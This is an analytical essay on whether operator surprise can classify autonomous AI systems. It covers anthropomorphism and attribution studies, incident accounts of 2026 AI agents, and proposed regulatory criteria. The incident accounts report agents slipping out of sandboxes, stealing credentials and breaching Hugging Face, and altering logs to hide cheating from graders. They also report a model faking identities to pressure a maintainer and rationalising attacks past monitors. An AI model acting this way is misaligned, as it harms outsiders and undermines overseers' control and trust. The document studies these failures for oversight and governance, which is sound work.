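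In 2010, Adam Waytz, Epley and colleagues tested the idea by giving people descriptions of gadgets, some predictable and some not. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that participants anthropomorphised the unpredictable gadgets significantly more. But the influence may run both ways, because attributing a mind to a thing also makes it seem more predictable. An engineer who thinks of her coding agent as an overeager junior colleague might therefore be less surprised by the borrowed login than one who thinks of it as a tool.

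Later evidence is mixed. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, recruited 54 people to make head movements with a robot. In one session the person and the robot mirrored each other, and in another they avoided doing so. Half the participants led and half followed. If unpredictability makes a robot seem more autonomous, and so more human, the robot should have seemed more human when it did not mirror the participant. The study found no such effect in the questionnaires, in how much money participants gave the robot in a sharing game, or in a reaction-time test of how closely they associated the robot with themselves.

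Heijnen and colleagues conclude that either their design was poor or synchrony makes no difference. They chose the sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Participants who led also knew beforehand that the robot would avoid copying them, which may have made its behaviour fairly unsurprising. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the gadget result.

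Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated a different study from the same line of research, on whether lonely people anthropomorphise more. They did not reproduce the original finding, according to the summary by Peer Community In, which reviews research plans in advance. In additional questions, however, people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they considered them less controllable. That fits the gadget result, but it is a correlation, and control is not the same as predictability, since a commuter can predict a punctual train without controlling it.

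Operators may be especially prone to anthropomorphising AI systems, because predicting a system's behaviour is a large part of their job. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, lists the perceived importance of predicting an agent's behaviour among the things that make people anthropomorphise it. If surprise itself makes operators see a mind, then "it surprised me" and "it seemed to have a will of its own" are not independent pieces of evidence.

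### How people assign causes

Observers who were never surprised also have to judge these events. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which people read a short story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

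In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, compared that story with two others. In one, the user ordered the hacking. In the other, the AI decided that money would increase its influence over society and chose both the goal and the method. The table gives the average ratings, the AI's first and the user's second.

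| Who chose what | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chose goal and method | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

Participants assigned much more cause and blame to the AI when it chose an unexpected method, but their ratings hardly changed when it also chose an unexpected goal. The difference in causal ratings between these two stories was not statistically significant. With about 55 people reading each story, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but not a large one.

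The remaining experiments, each with about 160 participants, changed the characters in the story or their roles. When an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose hacking, the human's causal rating was 92 and the AI's was 25. An AI that made the same choice had been rated 80. Another experiment added a developer who had skipped the security tests. The user's ratings fell, even though the story now said the user had left the system unsupervised. The AI's ratings hardly changed.

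The last experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but the average rating of how foreseeable the outcome was to the user fell from 42 to 18. Judgements about what an operator should have expected can depend on how many parts the AI is described as having.

Carro and Lagnado did not vary how surprising the hacking was. Their participants, all from Britain or the United States, read fiction that stated plainly who had decided what, whereas an operator usually has less information after a real incident. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how jurors or the public might react than of how operators do.

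### What experience teaches about an AI system

People who use a language model often judge what it can do by what it has already done. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on forecasting where AI systems will succeed, gives the hypothetical example of students who learn a chatbot's limits by using it for homework. The students want to avoid relying on it too much or too little, but according to the paper, people rarely achieve this balance.

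An operator can know how often a system succeeds without knowing when it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's results depend on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. The results of systems C and D depend on both in fairly simple ways. The results of E and F follow a complicated pattern, if they follow one at all.

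Experience improves operators' expectations only when they have met enough of the relevant cases and the failures follow a pattern they can detect. Suppose two operators have each made a hundred trips with system A, one on straight roads and the other in the mountains. A bad mountain trip will probably surprise only the first operator. With system F, a hundred trips might teach an operator almost nothing about the next one. Experience also goes out of date, because developers often replace the model behind a product. An operator may go on expecting what the old version did, much as the pilots did with their three versions of the flight software.

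Expectations can also concern the wrong thing. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may want the wording to surprise it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that the company needs to predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy the product. If the company reports that the speech was "unexpected", it may mean this as praise.

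### The same system with different operators

Operators who are new to a system tend to report too much surprise, even when they are honest, while those familiar with it tend to report too little because they may have stopped checking or grown used to odd behaviour.

In an invented example, a coding agent departs from its normal behaviour in 20 of 1,000 sessions. New operators notice 80% of these departures but are surprised by 5% of the ordinary sessions. Accustomed operators notice 30% of the departures and are surprised by 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

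| Operators | Departures reported | Ordinary sessions reported | Total reports | Share of reports that are departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 65 | 25% |
| Accustomed | 6 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 11 | 55% |

The new operators file about six times as many reports about an identical system. A rule that moved a system to a stricter tier after a set number of surprises would penalise a developer for selling to beginners. The developer could improve its record by waiting for customers to get used to the product, though the agent would still depart from its normal behaviour 20 times in every 1,000 sessions. Each report from an accustomed operator is more reliable, but these operators fail to report 14 of the 20 departures.

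### Would experts or panels do better?

One remedy would be to use the expectations of somebody better informed than the operator, and the simulator study gives this some support. None of the 14 experienced pilots had trouble programming a descent to avoid other traffic, but five of the six trainees could not describe how to do it. All six trainees wrongly predicted what the automation would do if the aircraft climbed too steeply, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three tasks. Experience helped much less with rare events, where pilots get little practice or feedback, and serious AI incidents may well be of this kind.

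Developers know more about a system's rules than any operator, but that can make them poor judges of what an operator should have expected. When Woods and Sarter asked designers about breakdowns between crews and automation, the designers said that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crews had behaved erratically. Both statements could be true of Bangalore without meaning that the pilot should have foreseen the open descent. People who review an accident have a similar problem. They know which information turned out to matter, so they wonder how anyone could have missed it. Experts therefore need a documented baseline as much as operators do.

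Pooling several people's expectations can cancel out individual mistakes, but not shared ones. Suppose 11 pilots vote independently on how the automation will behave, and each is as likely to be right as the 20 pilots in the simulator were. Twelve of those 20 knew where one type of automatic descent ends, so a majority of the 11 would be right about 75% of the time. Only four of the 20 gave the full procedure for abandoning a take-off, so a majority would get that right about 1% of the time, compared with 20% for a single pilot.

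The panel's score also depends on who is on it. Ruth gave the credential login a probability of 0.2, and Omar gave it 0.001. Their average is about 0.1, which puts the surprise at 3.3 bits, much closer to Ruth's 2.3 than to Omar's 10. With nine newcomers like Omar alongside Ruth, the average would be about 0.02 and the surprise 5.6 bits. Somebody would have to decide how many newcomers belong on the panel before its score could be interpreted.

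A statistical model could also make the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends training separate models to predict where an AI system will succeed, and describes a data science team that wants to use a language model's output only when such a model predicts that it will be correct. For liability, the paper similarly proposes asking whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm. Under that test, Omar's astonishment would not count as evidence if a model trained on past sessions had put the chance of the login at 0.2. But the test would also hold him to a forecast he may have had no way to make.

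## What did the AI incidents of 2026 reveal about surprised operators?

The operators in the best-documented incidents of 2026 were experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, were measuring how well models could attack computer systems. They had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary customers in order to see the models' full abilities. They still did not foresee that the models would attack real companies and people. The three sets of tests differed most in what each operator believed about internet access.

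| Tests | Task | Internet access | What the operator expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer | Blocked, apart from a service for installing software | Each agent would work alone in an isolated environment |
| AISI, July | Retrieve protected data from a simulated network | Deliberately switched on | The agent would attack only the simulated network |
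| Anthropic, through an outside partner | Cybersecurity exercises in a simulation | Switched on by mistake | The agent could not reach any real system |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned the software-installation service into a message board, exploited flaws in it to get online, and searched for solutions to their tasks. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials they had found on the public internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

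Most of this was a case of unexpected means, because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. The test itself contributed to the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

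Many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer. They had read the published version of the test, and their written reasoning shows that they thought the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents were still pursuing the assigned task, but with a false belief about how OpenAI would score it. An investigator who knew only how OpenAI's grader worked could easily have concluded that they had a goal of their own.

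Other agents are more likely to have pursued a goal their operator didn't expect. They stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, which some of them called a "swarm". One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action against Hugging Face, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had not set these goals, though the agents seem to have picked them up from others that were mostly still trying to pass the test.

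Some agents read the same board and refused to join in. One described the attacks on it as "clearly unethical". Anyone who classified the model by its most surprising session would miss these refusals.

### The UK test of Mythos 5

AISI ran its challenge 122 times across several models. Its *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Nine of the 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

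In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute was surprised, and Out-Law quotes it as saying that it had never seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world.

AISI accepted part of the responsibility. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as admitting that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

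Mythos 5 had also described the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. AISI's researchers replayed the session to test this.

### Replaying the attack with better information

A long session contains more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was live.

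The researchers ran 25 sessions at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. A simulator with no internet access generated the result of every command, so the replays could not harm anyone. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every session. The researchers counted an attack as continuing if Mythos 5 carried out a harmful action against the maintainer, attempted one or prepared for one. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 sessions.

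The explicit ban therefore did far more to prevent the attack than the information about harm. This suggests that the lack of a ban was an important cause of the original attack, but that lack can't explain the three sessions in which the model ignored a ban. A ban in the operator's own instructions, where a model would normally find one, might have worked better than a ban in a summary.

The clarifications changed only what Mythos 5 knew about its target, and the attack remained just as useful for completing the assigned task. Its persistence therefore need not indicate an unexpected end, though it looks like the convergence that would. Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all concluding that he or she was simulated. The most common cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human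 programmers keep such a file. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it was probably directed at completing the task. To look for an unexpected end, they would have to remove the task's reward, perhaps by giving Mythos 5 the protected data and seeing whether it still attacked.

Other models showed the same gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

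### How often models attack

A single incident gives little idea of how often a model behaves that way. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a cybersecurity task and could attack someone unconnected with the task. The table gives the share of sessions in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for sessions without an attempt, the main reason that appeared in the models' reasoning.

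| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
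| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An operator who has read this table should be least surprised when the most dangerous model attacks. In one of these scenarios, an attack by Mythos 5 would have a surprisal of 0.7 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for Opus 5. A rule that imposed stricter duties on more surprising systems would be stricter on Opus 5, even though it attacked about one-sixtieth as often as Mythos 5.

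GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where an attack is easier.

The simulated setting makes some of the rates hard to interpret. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's sessions, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its sessions that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, while newer Claude models suspected this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' lower rates. Järviniemi and colleagues' data cannot settle this, because both changed at once.

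### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In Anthropic's case, the operator had given the model false information. Anthropic's outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic traced four incidents to tests this partner had built. In one incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

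The main cause of the surprise was a fault in the test environment. The operator had described the target company as simulated, so an attack on it was roughly what the operator had asked for. But the fault may not fully explain the surprise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic, like AISI, found that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated.

Later that year, the company published a report on less serious conduct, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the cases, all on real websites or servers, into four kinds:

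- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Most of the actions look like unexpected means, since getting around a paywall or a tool's limits is a way to reach information a task needs. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic withheld details at the organisations' request and to protect their systems. Submitting a form, for example, could be an ordinary step or a serious overreach, depending on what the operator had asked for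 and permitted.

### What the investigators relied on

Surprise prompted some of these investigations, but the investigators needed other evidence to find the causes. The most basic evidence was the record of what the agents did. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. A Hugging Face employee concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The logs support this as far as destruction is concerned, but the agents still stole credentials and private data.

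The models' written reasoning helped explain why they acted, but it is weaker evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that they had no clear way to verify it. They also note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw, so investigators could still use those logs.

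Investigators also compared what the agents did with what they were allowed to do. In OpenAI's case, agents broke through a restriction, whereas in AISI's, they were allowed to use the internet but not to attack outsiders.

Replays then showed that the operator's choice of set-up had a very large effect on the behaviour that had surprised it. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers.

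Finally, investigators searched sessions that had not surprised anyone. AISI noticed unusual data transfers, then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found the 10 with unsanctioned actions. It has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million the search flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

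### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists often described these systems as "rogue". Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face attack a "rogue AI incident". Critics of the word, including the technology site Techdirt and the journalist Eoin Higgins, argue that it makes a lack of restrictions look like intent on the machine's part. Others, including the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, see a real problem when delegation becomes loss of control.

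The two sides disagree less than it seems, because "rogue" can mean either that a system exceeded its authority or that it had a purpose of its own. The critics mainly object to the suggestion that it had its own purpose. Exceeding its authority is enough to justify the worry about loss of control, since an agent can do great damage while pursuing exactly the goal its operator gave it.

The critics' reading fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests best. The Next Web similarly wrote that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Claude attacked a target that its operator had described as simulated, so a journalist who called it rogue for that would be blaming the model for a network error.

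It fits AISI's case only in part. The institute had left internet access on and had not told the models to avoid it, and the "DO NOT ATTACK" section stopped most of the replayed attacks. But Mythos 5 also created fake identities to deceive a stranger, and in the replays it kept attacking after reading that the stranger was real. Few operators would think to forbid such acts in advance, and an operator who has to list them all before delegating a task has only limited control over the system.

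OpenAI's case is the clearest example of delegation becoming loss of control. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, then regained internet access after the company had repaired the service they were using. The reduced safeguards and unsolved tasks that critics can point to help explain the agents' behavior, but they don't show that OpenAI was in control.

The same distinction applies outside laboratories. When a coding agent deleted the production data of the software company PocketOS, nobody could tell from the loss alone whether the agent had bypassed a restriction or used access that somebody had left open. An investigator would need the agent's instructions, permissions and command log to tell which happened, and the answer would not by itself settle who should pay for the loss.

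### Did the surprise come early enough?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
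- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed the software-installation service, OpenAI took it offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.
- **11 July:** Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the breach the next day.

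The June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes, came two weeks before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came eight days after they ran those commands. The early observations were useful, but nobody conveyed them forcefully enough to the right people. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant the message board was. Outside reviewers could not fully examine these failures. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

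AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but it had noticed data leaving its systems and missed the deception of the maintainer. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, stopped the malicious code. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This review trigger has a default action, so staff can stop a system without first deciding whether it has gone rogue.

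## How do goal-setting, self-modification and resource acquisition compare as criteria?

Unlike staff responding to an alert, a regulator classifying AI systems has to decide what kind of system each one is, often before anything has gone wrong. Operator surprise comes too late to help, because the system has already acted. Three rival criteria concern the system more directly: whether it sets its own goals, whether it modifies itself, and whether it acquires resources beyond what its operator gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the goal and resource criteria fairly well, since some took up goals from other agents and they collected credentials that nobody had given them.

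### Goal-setting

Goal-setting means forming or changing the ends a system pursues, as opposed to choosing the means to ends somebody else has set. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "goal autonomy" and the second "solution autonomy", crediting the distinction to earlier work by Miehling and colleagues. On this account, the user of an agentic system keeps goal autonomy and gives the system solution autonomy. The system then picks its own methods, changes them as it gets new information, recruits other AI systems to help, and acts directly, for example by making payments.

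Reed and colleagues trace unexpected behaviour to solution autonomy. If they are right, an operator surprised by an agent has usually seen the effects of a freedom she granted on purpose. The engineer let her coding agent decide how to fix the test, and it used a colleague's credential. The other failures they list also don't require the system to have a goal of its own. An agent may recruit untrustworthy helpers, put its user's aims ahead of customers' interests, or break through constraints that hinder its task.

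Their claim that only the human user has goal autonomy describes how people set these systems up, so it can't rule out exceptions, such as the OpenAI agents that worked for the "swarm". A means to one goal can also become a goal itself. Opening the database is a means of passing the test, but once the agent adopts it as a sub-goal, it looks for ways to do that too. Interference can help here too. If the engineer grants permission to open the database, an agent that used the credential only for the test should stop using the credential.

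ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight, as Gipiškis and colleagues quote it. This is much stricter than the everyday meaning. A driverless taxi can't decide to deliver parcels instead of carrying passengers, so it isn't autonomous in this sense. It can still rank high on the standard's separate scale of automation, whose top level covers systems that can perform their entire mission without external intervention.

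The phrase "domain of use" also makes the definition broader than goal-setting. When OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, they left the domain that OpenAI intended. OpenAI's intention never changed, so it is debatable whether leaving the domain counts as modifying it, and a regulator who borrowed the definition would have to decide.

Goal-setting matters for risk because an operator's instructions limit a system only while its goals come from those instructions. If an accounting agent adopts a goal unrelated to accounting, knowing its assigned task no longer helps anyone predict what it will do.

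Goal-setting is the hardest of the three criteria to test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a tester can check an agent with a simple goal, such as summarising documents, by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote. When the goal involves long plans or trade-offs between values, people struggle to judge the results directly, and the tester may have to examine the model's internal workings. Goals that nobody assigned are even harder to test for because the tester doesn't know what to look for, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the agent has no such goals.

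The goal-setting criterion covers some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. One definition of agents that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel review describes simulated characters who cook breakfast, go to work and plan the next day. These characters choose their own errands but can affect only the simulation. A rule limited to systems with goals of their own might well have left out Claude Mythos 5, which apparently attacked the software maintainer to complete its assigned task.

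### Self-modification

Writers use "self-modification" for at least three things. One is learning after deployment, as when a spam filter adjusts itself with each message. Another is a system editing its own safeguards, as when an agent deletes a line from the list of commands it must not run. A third is replication, as when a program installs itself on a second computer. Gipiškis and colleagues reserve the term "autopoietic", or self-producing, for systems that modify or copy themselves.

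Learning, editing safeguards and replicating create different risks. If a system learns, the version in use is no longer the one testers approved. If it edits its safeguards, it may remove protections the approval relied on. If it replicates, shutting down one copy leaves the others running. A single category for "self-modifying systems" would impose the same duties for a spam filter that learns as for a program that spreads across a network.

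Learning can make a system safer. In *INSYTE*, their framework for classifying AI systems, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) treat adaptiveness as the ability to keep working when conditions change. Systems at the lowest level work only in a controlled environment without uncertainty or change, while those at the highest cope with many kinds of change, including some that nobody foresaw, and become more resilient over time. An inspection drone that adjusts when a sensor fails is probably safer than one that doesn't.

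*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and argues that complete freedom to do so could let a system override human control. The paper's scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code.

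Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the top level with two commands, one that creates code from a user's request and one that executes it. An ordinary coding agent does both whenever it writes and runs a short script to check a calculation. Their objection to full autonomy depends heavily on the words "beyond predefined constraints", which the two commands don't include. Writing code is also different from self-modification. An agent can write a thousand-line program to sort invoices without changing itself, but a one-line edit to its list of forbidden commands may change it a great deal.

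Self-modification is easier to detect than a new goal. A developer can record a digital fingerprint of a system's parameters, instructions and safeguards before the system goes into use, then compare it with a later one. Two investigators who compare the same fingerprints will get the same answer, regardless of how surprised they are. But the comparison shows only that something changed. To find out whether a system is able to change itself, testers have to let it try in an isolated environment.

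A self-modification criterion also needs a definition of the system. Many agents save notes that they read at the start of later sessions, which can alter their behaviour without changing the model's parameters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that adding memory or tools can turn the same base model into a different kind of agent. Defining the system as its parameters would exclude the notes, but including everything it reads would count every agent that saves a file for later as self-modifying.

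Either definition would miss the borrowed login, because the coding agent changed nothing about itself.

### Resource acquisition

Money, computing power and access rights are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may try to get more of them whatever its goal. AI safety researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. If it holds, a regulator can worry about resource acquisition without knowing a system's ultimate goal, which avoids the main difficulty with goal-setting. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, took a related approach. The company looked for a basic level of "instrumental reasoning ability" at which a model could undermine human control. It described the approach as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting or rejecting the risk.

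One objection is that a useful resource isn't always worth the trouble of getting it. Suppose a coding agent has a 60% chance of passing a test with the access it has, and a 90% chance with an administrator's account. Trying to get the account carries a probability *q* that somebody notices and ends the session, in which case the test fails. The chance of success by that route is:

P(success) = 0.9 × (1 − *q*)

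This equals 60% when *q* is one-third. The agent does better on its own task by leaving the account alone if supervisors catch more than a third of such attempts, and by taking it if nobody is watching. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore depends on the system's surroundings as well as its goal.

Another objection concerns the word "most". The argument considers all the goals a system could have, but developers don't pick goals at random. They train models on limited tasks and try to make them respect permissions. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the agents that stole Hugging Face credentials had been trained this way too.

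Testers can measure resource acquisition in a closed environment with dummy accounts and fake money. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, tests it alongside replication in four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of secure storage, getting the copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in 9 of the 20 families.

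One success in ten attempts is a fairly low bar, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of meeting it. But a system that can keep trying may need only one success. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with making their copies last. The scores are too old to show what current models can do.

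RepliBench measures ability, but a model that can acquire resources may rarely do so unasked. Lim and Neo's experiment with the colleague's credential came closer to measuring inclination, because nobody had told the agents to find a way in. They rarely used the credential. A regulator would need both measurements, because a model that can acquire resources but rarely does requires different precautions from one that often tries but has little ability.

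Resource acquisition also covers a lot of ordinary software. A program that rents extra servers when a website gets busy acquires computing power, and a successful trading program acquires money. The criterion misses systems that have too much access from the start. An agent that can already delete a company's production data doesn't need to acquire anything to do serious damage.

### Whether somebody authorised it

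A user can order a system to modify itself or acquire resources. For example, a company might tell an agent to rent fifty servers, rewrite its instructions and install a copy of itself on a backup machine. If the agent does all this, it has followed orders, and the company has little reason to conclude that it has a will of its own.

Authorisation matters less when the aim is to measure what a system can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, includes the category "autonomous replication and adaptation". This covers the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". A model needs much the same abilities to copy itself for a criminal as to copy itself unasked, so it makes sense to count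 both when setting a risk tier.

Permission matters much more when an investigator reviews a particular event, and it has to come from someone with the right to give it. The engineer can let an agent use her own account but not her colleague's, and OpenAI could have opened its own servers to its agents but not Hugging Face's. An investigator therefore needs to know who owned the resource as well as what the operator wrote. Even if the operator wrote "do whatever it takes", they may have had no right to grant most of what that seems to allow.

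An authorised action can still be dangerous. An agent that copies itself onto hundreds of computers with a careless operator's permission may be more dangerous than one that edits its own notes without asking.

### Profiles with four or eight dimensions

Some researchers avoid choosing one criterion by describing a system on several scales at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four, each with levels from 0 to 5:

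- **Autonomy:** how far the system can act without outside direction or control
- **Efficacy:** how much it can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is
- **Goal complexity:** how well it can break a goal into sub-goals, put them in order and balance them
- **Generality:** how many kinds of task it can do

Efficacy combines a system's impact, which can be minor (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3), with its environment, which can be simulated (1), mediated by people (2) or physical (3). In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, the level always equals the sum of the two numbers minus one. A robot with a minor impact on the physical world therefore scores 3, the same as an adviser with an intermediate impact through the people it advises. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment.

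They applied the scales to four systems, all now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo beat the best human players with moves that astonished experts, but it scores lowest on three of the four scales. The car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy but is less general than either language model, so no single ranking would fit all four systems.

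Goal-setting appears only at level 5 of goal complexity, which covers both agents that generate their own goals without limit and agents that interpret vague objectives. These abilities are quite different, since an assistant that works out what "tidy up this report" means is still serving its user's goal.

The environment categories also have a gap. A "mediated" system affects the world only through people and a "physical" one moves tangible objects, but a coding agent that deletes a live database over a network does neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude a 3 for efficacy because it acted mainly through people but could also act more directly through software connections. That was reasonable for a chatbot with a few tools, but agents now do much more of their work through such connections.

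Porter and colleagues criticise the four scales for combining too much. Their own framework has eight dimensions, also with levels from 0 to 5:

- **System design:** underspecification and adaptiveness
- **Functionality:** breadth and depth
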